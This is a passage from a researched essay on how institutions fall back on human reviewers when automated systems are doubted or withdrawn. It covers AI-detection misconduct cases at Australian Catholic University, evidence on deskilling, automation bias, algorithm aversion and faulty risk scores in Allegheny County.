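A university could use the disagreement instead of trying to remove it. University of Cambridge (2026) suggested that a large gap between the two marks could flag an essay for another human reading. This is sensible and would also maintain a supply of human marks for comparison, but it saves less labour than replacing the human marker. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that marking 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each, means reading and writing 85,000 words. OpRaise warns that once universities have moved staff and money elsewhere, they may struggle to return to human marking.

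### Cheating cases at Australian Catholic University

A marker can defend a mark by pointing to something in the essay. Deciding whether a student or a chatbot wrote the essay is harder, because either could have produced the same paragraph.

In 2023 Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added a detector for AI-generated writing. That May, Australian Catholic University's (ACU) *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* warned staff about the risks and told them to look for other signs of AI use. If the detector gave a score below 20 percent, staff were to refer only cases with very strong independent evidence. A year later, ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* acknowledged that suitable evidence might be difficult to find.

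ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in the Australian broadcaster ABC's report *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate job. The university told another student that a ten-week wait was within the time allowed, and attributed it to the number of referrals and a shortage of staff.

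Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any based on the detector alone, which it dismissed immediately. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

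The published figures are hard to reconcile. Broadley also said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If only 600 of the 6,000 referrals were about something else, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, a fifth of all referrals, unless staff upheld many of the AI cases on other grounds. ACU dismissed another quarter, which leaves more than half of the cases unexplained. Either the leaked total is too high, as Broadley says, or many accusations ended without a clear finding. The dismissal rate also doesn't measure how many students were innocent, because a university may drop a case against someone who cheated if it lacks proof.

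ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, after knowing about its problems for more than a year. Removing it did not give staff a better way to identify chatbot-written work. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80 of those and 18 of the honest ones. A reviewer then has to find the 18 false alarms among the 98 flagged essays, but the text may contain nothing that distinguishes them from the other 80. Without the detector, the reviewer has all 1,000 essays to consider and no flags to narrow the search.

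Marking experience may not help much in spotting AI-written answers. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly entered AI-written answers in the university's online exams, and the markers failed to flag 94 percent of them. The markers had no particular reason to be suspicious. If warned, they might have caught more, but they would probably also have accused more honest students.

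Staff therefore had to look for evidence outside the essay. ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes, typed drafts and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended. Students also had to meet staff who, they said, knew little about their degrees. Good drafts can be persuasive, but an honest student may not have kept any. Questioning mainly tests whether a student understands the essay now. A student who wrote it five months ago may have forgotten the details, and one who didn't write it can study it before the meeting.

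Even knowing for certain who wrote a text would not settle whether a student cheated. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a detector estimates whether a text contains AI-assisted writing, while misconduct depends on what the university allowed and what the student disclosed. Academics at ACU told the ABC that the rules on AI either did not exist or changed every semester. Two lecturers could therefore agree on how a student wrote an essay but disagree about whether it was cheating.

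The University of Sydney instead permits AI in some assessments. Staff don't have to decide who wrote every sentence of that work, and can concentrate on checking what students know in the other assessments. Supervised exams are the obvious way to do this, but they take staff time and test something different from an essay written at home over several weeks. Marks from before and after such a change would also not be comparable.

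## Whether reviewers lose skill when a machine does the routine work

The teachers whose grades replaced the algorithm's in England had never stopped assessing students, so they had at least kept in practice. Most institutions that automate a task can't count on this. If a machine has marked the routine essays or settled the routine claims for several years, some of the people who take the work back will not have done it in all that time, and others will never have done it.

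*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People therefore get the unusual cases, which demand more skill than ordinary ones.

Operators build skill through ordinary work. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they most easily recall the knowledge they use often. An operator who only watches gets little of this practice. Even highly motivated people also can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

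Someone running a process by hand also knows what has just happened and what is likely to happen next. A person who steps in after a failure has to work this out first, perhaps in very little time. These weaknesses are hidden in the early years of automation because the first operators, unlike their successors, learned the job by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the fewest chances to practise.

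This was an argument rather than a measurement, and some of it depends on the pace of the work. A plant operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, while a caseworker can usually take an hour to read the file.

### Three failures that look alike

A caseworker who takes over from a machine may get a claim wrong because she has forgotten the rule. She may also know the rule but not know that the claimant's circumstances changed last month, because the machine handled the change. Or she may have joined after the machine was introduced and never learned the rule.

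*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill through disuse, and suggests bringing back the practice that the machine displaced. By that definition, only the caseworker who has forgotten the rule is deskilled. The caseworker who missed the change of circumstances needs a better handover, and the one who never learned the rule needs full training, which takes much longer than a refresher.

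A test of how well people work without the machine can't distinguish a skill they have lost from one they never had, unless the institution also has their earlier results. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, but the decline is visible only if somebody keeps assessing them.

### An accounting firm without its software

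An accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees used a specialised program for seven years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. After the firm withdrew the program, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed staff for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

Accountants spread the cost of a fixed asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In this country, the amount deducted each year in a company's own accounts often differs from the amount in its tax return. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and the company deducts €10,000 in its accounts for the first year but €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does, the mismatches build up and become very hard to trace.

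Before 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The new program calculated the depreciation, accounted for changes in the law and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask, and one accountant, called Mary in the study, pasted them into her replies. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped checking them closely and rarely looked at how the program had processed the figures, although it could show them.

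The firm's one precaution was to send one accountant to outside courses and have that person teach the others. But outside training was optional for everyone else, nobody tested what they knew, and one of them, Amy, recalled often tuning out of the internal sessions.

In 2015 managers decided to move everything to a single accounting system to simplify the firm's IT, not because they had lost trust in the old program. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had attended the courses was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

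Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. Amy said the staff had not really known that the program did this, or that anybody needed to. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the subject well, asked an accountant where the numbers in a tax report came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

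The firm called in consultants from the program's vendor, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. Meanwhile the accountants studied tax law and the program's manual, and used old client files to work out how the program had calculated its results. Managers ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and told staff to write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the program, skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

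Some of this was deskilling. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm and long experience with fixed assets, told the researchers she now felt unsure how to do the task. Amy and Mary had joined around the time the program arrived or a few years later, and had never mastered the task's finer points. The most damaging mistake, though, was leaving out a step the staff did not know existed. A written list of everything the program did might have prevented it, even if nobody's skill had improved.

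The study gives a convincing account of how skill can fade unnoticed, but it doesn't show how much skill the firm lost, because it relies on 25 interviews with 16 people and nobody tested the accountants before or after the change. Frimpong's warning that human ability may not come back when a system is removed is not independent support, because it cites an earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018).

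The firm was also fortunate that it could still turn to the vendor. An institution that withdrew a program because it no longer trusted the vendor would be much worse off.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers have measured whether this happens. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the screen. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

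Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. If reviewers' ability to find errors fell in the same proportion, a team that used to catch 80 of every 100 errors would catch 63.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets out several objections to the study. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. It did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

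The mix of patients can greatly affect detection rates. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56 percent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, if patients with symptoms replaced surveillance patients in 22 of every 100 colonoscopies, detection would fall by about six percentage points with no change in anyone's skill. Explaining the whole fall would take a large shift in the mix, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

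Without withdrawal times, it is unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just hurried when the AI was off. Patients are no better off either way, but an institution can correct haste much faster than lost skill. The objection about advanced growths is weaker because these are less common than adenomas in general, and a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in detection.

Margondai and colleagues add that another trial found no benefit from this kind of AI, and they think this makes dependence on it less plausible. But people can come to depend on a tool that doesn't help them.

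The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

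The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. After the AI was removed, the margin of error for the experienced doctors ran from roughly 23 to 31 percent, so their true rate could have fallen by about five points, nearly as much as the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported.

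Another difference between the two studies is that Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. One possible cause is that AI changes how doctors look at the screen, since an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less when it was on.

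If the loss is temporary, reviewers would gradually regain their skill during a long fallback, but the first weeks would still be risky. The Norwegian trial provides little evidence about those weeks because it pooled examinations over months. Its doctors had also used AI for only 69 to 312 examinations each, far less exposure than the accountants' seven years.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster than before. But the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harms are. The Norwegian trial, which the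 review does not include, makes that caution look even more justified.

### What pilots forget

Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation was available. For the most part, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

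Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found less reassuring results for manual control. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. The study compared different groups of pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument well.

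The two studies may disagree about manual control partly because a pilot can fly safely but less precisely than before. For reviewers, the decline in thinking skills matters more, because their work is almost entirely mental. A caseworker has to keep track of the evidence, decide what to check next and notice that a payslip is missing. If those abilities fade first in reviewers too, being able to operate the case system is weak evidence that someone can still judge a case.

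### People who never learned

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill, unlike the pilots and experienced doctors, who already had one to lose. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

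The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper gives this as 17 percent, though it is closer to 15.) The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of the group without it. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

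The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a person needs to check a machine's code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

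The experiment was randomised, so it is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, an AI company where Tamkin works, though the result is unfavourable to the company's products. The quiz came straight after at most 35 minutes of work with Trio, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

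People may also become less willing to work without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved more problems with AI, but after losing it they solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had it. More people dropped out of the comparison group in the first experiment, which may have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. A reviewer who gives up on a difficult file may seem to have lost skill even though she could have finished it.

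Good results with the machine can hide a loss of skill from a manager. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI than they later did without it. In the later test, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

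### Aids that teach and skills nobody misses

Using a machine can leave people better at the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had let it write for them kept no advantage once it was taken away.

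*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. The evidence on calculators is much stronger. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' skills.

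People probably learn more from an aid when they still have to work out the answer. A student with a calculator must decide what to calculate, but a marker who receives a finished score has nothing left to work out unless she forms her own view first.

Other skills disappear without much harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, better technology meant they no longer needed to. This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but it gives little reassurance to an institution planning a fallback. Chehade's colleagues could do without the old method because the new one kept working and improving, while an institution needs its fallback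 when the new method is no longer available or trusted.

### How far the evidence applies to reviewers

None of these studies measured the skills of exam markers, welfare caseworkers or content moderators before and after automation. Checkers judged only 62 percent of Services Australia's recalculations of old debts accurate, but this does not establish deskilling. There was no earlier accuracy figure for the same work, and the difficult rules and poor records could also explain the errors.

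A proper study would test reviewers twice on similar sets of cases with agreed answers, once before the machine is introduced and again a year later without its help. It would also need a comparison group that kept deciding cases by hand. Otherwise, a harder second set of cases or a change in the rules could be mistaken for lost skill.

Until somebody runs such tests, the case that reviewers lose skill depends on how closely their work resembles the jobs researchers have studied. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They warn that most research in the field concerns the control of complex technical systems, often in emergencies, and so does not apply directly to office work. Essay markers, too, do not have to take over from a machine in an emergency.

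The accountants are the best guide to what might happen to caseworkers. Both apply complicated rules that change often, and a missed step may go unnoticed for months. Exam markers are probably at less risk, because in states such as Massachusetts they have to train on each question and pass a qualifying test before they score it. A marker who had lost the skill would probably fail the test before scoring any answers, though the state would then have to find another marker.

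Content moderators, like the colonoscopy doctors, look for rare problems in a long stream of images. But moderators who handle the cases a machine escalates still get plenty of practice, though it may be the wrong kind. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, two in five of those sent to reviewers contained an error, compared with about one in 45 of the rest. A reviewer used to escalated cases might see errors that aren't there in ordinary ones, or miss the kinds of error that the machine never flagged.

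For an institution that has relied on a machine for years, staff turnover may be a bigger problem than forgetting. American disability offices lost an average of 19 percent of their examiners each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only 23 of every 100 reviewers would remain after seven years, which is how long the accounting firm used its program. More would remain if newcomers left sooner than veterans. If the institution had trained the replacements only to work with the machine, most of its reviewers would have no earlier skill for a refresher course to restore.

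## How reviewers treat a machine they only partly trust

Institutions often keep a doubted system running under human review, partly because too few people can do the work unaided. The reviewers see the machine's advice, trust it in some cases and not in others, and make the final decision themselves. This works only if they reject wrong advice far more often than right advice.

In this example, a machine advises on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, so rejecting correct advice always produces a wrong decision. The table shows how many wrong decisions each of four kinds of reviewer would make, first when the machine is wrong on 100 cases and then when drift has raised that number to 300.

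| Reviewer | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong decisions if the machine errs on 100 | Wrong decisions if it errs on 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 300 |
| Mostly trusts it | 80% | 2% | 98 | 254 |
| Doubts it | 40% | 10% | 130 | 190 |
| Distrusts it | 20% | 25% | 245 | 235 |

The reviewer who doubts the machine catches 60 of its 100 mistakes but reverses 90 correct decisions, so the agency would have made fewer wrong decisions without her. After the drift, she prevents a net 110 wrong decisions with the same habits. In yes-or-no cases, overriding the machine helps only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. A reviewer can't easily tell whether she meets that standard, because the answer depends on how often the machine is wrong.

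### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simple flight simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, by pressing the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges were always right.

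The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the screen.

The 3 percent figure makes the students without the aid look more accurate than they were, because pressing any button counted as noticing one of those six events. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct button counted, they got 18 percent wrong. But the same scoring applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between 3 and 41 percent.

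Overall, the aid still helped. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid itself was right on 88, so students who also had perfect instruments did barely better than the aid would have done alone.

These students did not trust the aid much either. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Doubting a machine in general evidently doesn't lead people to check it when it is wrong.

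Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did adding the word "verify" to each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

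Professionals also rely on automated systems when the output is wrong. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to consult. They said afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

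A caseworker usually has more time than a pilot, which should make checking easier. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this. A caseworker with one file open is therefore at less risk than the students were, but a growing backlog would remove much of that advantage.

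Institutions also need to know why a reviewer followed the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which a person does not check for contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. More time per case might help with the weak form, but it would do little for a reviewer who has read the evidence and fears being blamed for wrongly overruling the machine.

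### Rejecting right advice

People can also abandon a good machine because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 people in total.

In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to forecast how well past students had done on the course, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to see how the model had done on 15 students, how their own forecasts had done, both, or neither. Each person then chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for ten more forecasts, and earned a dollar for each one that came close enough.

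The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Vanity does not fully explain this, because seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts.

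Random assignment makes this strong evidence that seeing the mistakes caused the change. But people had to choose the model for all ten forecasts or none, whereas a reviewer can accept a model's advice on one case and reject it on the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting reviewers make small changes may therefore keep them from discarding the advice, though some of the changes will make it worse.

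When an institution has just repaired a faulty system, reviewers may keep rejecting the system's advice even though it is reliable again. The experiments took about 20 minutes, so they can't show how long such distrust lasts.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Students in laboratory experiments have little at stake. The best evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models used public records to estimate how likely each child was to be removed from home or reported again, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the case.

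If a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, the system labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The name was misleading, because a screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

Some of the system's database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if parts of a family's history did not exist, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared them with what the screeners did. The data covered 11,802 cases, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

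| What the screener saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All labelled cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners followed the wrong labels less often than labels in general. The 66 percent for all labels includes the wrong ones, so the figure for correct labels must have been higher, but the study does not give it. The county investigated 57 percent of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about 45 percent of all the cases in which screeners had a choice. Given that baseline, and because some of the wrongly labelled families probably needed a visit anyway, the 57 percent may not reflect poor judgement.

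The screeners were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated about twice as many when the true score was higher. They investigated families that should have had the mandatory label about as often whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They did not clearly correct for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. This may be because a serious history in a file is easier to notice than the absence of one.

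The reviewers did use the tool's score, but they did not treat it as final. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that it would have labeled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent.

They could do this because they had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to judge such cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this contributed to the result, and wonder whether screeners trained after the tool arrived would do as well. That worry is reasonable, because skills can fade or never form when a machine does the work.

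The results of the investigations also support the screeners' decisions. When screeners ordered investigations of families whose displayed scores of 11 to 15 were too low, more than half of those families went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families with displayed scores in that range. A fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score, so the study is good evidence for letting people overrule the machine.

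The study has two weaknesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the models should have produced, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Some records also changed between the call and the recalculation. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have spotted a risk that the records did not yet show. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

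The screeners also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the system was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown them the data behind each score. The screeners' good judgement limited the harm, but the county still needed someone to check the software.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers who are free to overrule the machine can also introduce prejudice. Suppose a machine wrongly recommends action against 100 people in each of two groups. If reviewers follow 80 of those recommendations for one group and 50 for the other, the final decisions are unequal even though the machine made the same number of errors in each.

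Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it with decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. The first experiment found no automation bias, because people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

The second experiment confirmed that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The bias seems to have come from people favoring advice that fits what they already believe, rather than from deference to machines.

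A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The result for minority teachers therefore shows that selective adherence can happen, but not that it is common among officials.

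Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable problem in Allegheny County. After the county introduced the tool, the share of cases investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated did not appear to depend on neighbourhood poverty.

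An institution can look for selective adherence by comparing how often reviewers override similar advice about different groups. The overall override rate can look normal even when reviewers override too often for one group and too rarely for another, because the two can average out.

### What a reviewer never finds out

Reviewers often see what happened only in the cases where they acted, which makes it harder to learn from experience when to trust the machine. In Allegheny County, investigations revealed whether families needed services. If a screener dismissed a high score and nobody visited, the county had no such finding to check the screener's decision against.

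*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gürkan, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically, using the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the patient has cancer only if the biopsy goes ahead.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A machine recommends a biopsy for 100 patients, and the doctor also picks 100, following her own judgement whenever the two disagree.

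| Who recommends a biopsy | Patients | Cancers | Does the doctor find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Only the doctor | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the machine | 40 | 25 | No |
| Neither | 860 | 15 | No |

The doctor finds 60 cancers. With the same number of biopsies, the machine's choices would have found 75, including 50 of the doctor's 60. The other 25 are in patients she never tested, so her records show the ten cancers the machine missed but not the 25 she missed, and the machine wrongly appears less accurate than she is.

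A more sophisticated doctor would allow for the missing results, but she would still have little to learn from. Suppose she initially thinks the machine is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is right 70 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives

new odds that it is good = old odds × (chance of this result if good ÷ chance if poor)

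A confirmed success multiplies the odds that the machine is 90% rather than 70% accurate by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. A confirmed mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one-third, so one mistake outweighs four successes. It can therefore be reasonable to lose trust in a machine faster than one gains it. This may explain some of what Dietvorst and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake.

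If nobody checks whether the machine's advice was right, a reviewer's estimate of whether it is better than she is doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gürkan show that even a reviewer who updates her beliefs correctly can remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without learning which of them is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both work, points out that constant overriding is therefore not proof of a prejudice against machines. Telling such a reviewer to be more open-minded would not show her whether the machine's advice had been right.

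Some of the missing results turn up later, when an undiagnosed patient develops symptoms or someone reports the same child again. But these results can take years, and they come from unrepresentative cases, much like appeals against removed videos. Exam marking largely avoids this problem because anyone can reread an essay, whatever mark it received. For other decisions, the institution has to investigate some of the cases its reviewers would dismiss. This is fairly easy to justify for a benefit claim, but much harder when the investigation requires a biopsy.

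### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Explanations meant to improve a reviewer's judgement can make it worse when they list the reasons for the machine's recommendation, as they usually do. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people given such explanations often followed wrong advice. One likely reason is that people read the explanations only superficially.

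Buçinca and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose, then explained why its own recommendation differed. If it recommended one exercise where most people would pick another, it described only the relevant differences between the two. In an online experiment with 628 people, those who received these contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who received the usual kind, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

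This is encouraging for a return to human review, since people who learn from the machine will be more useful without it. But choosing exercises is much simpler than judging a disability claim, and the study measured learning only over a short period. The system also has to predict the reviewer's likely answer. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach people less, though the difference was only marginally significant.

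Institutions can also make reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca and colleagues report that this significantly reduces reliance on wrong recommendations, although people like it less. It also takes longer, which matters when cases are already waiting. An institution could reserve it for decisions where errors do the most harm.

The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores, which estimate how likely each piece of advice is to be right. When the scores are accurate, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time should usually defer to advice marked 95 percent and usually trust her own judgment over advice marked 60 percent. But after drift, advice marked 95 percent may be right only 75 percent of the time, and she will then defer when she shouldn't. In Allegheny County, a confidence score calculated from the same faulty zeros might have given no warning.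 Confidence scores are most useful when someone regularly compares them with actual results.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of many experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, especially when the AI was stronger. It also cites a trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. An institution should therefore compare how the reviewer and the machine perform together with how each performs alone, rather than assume that adding a person makes the system safer.

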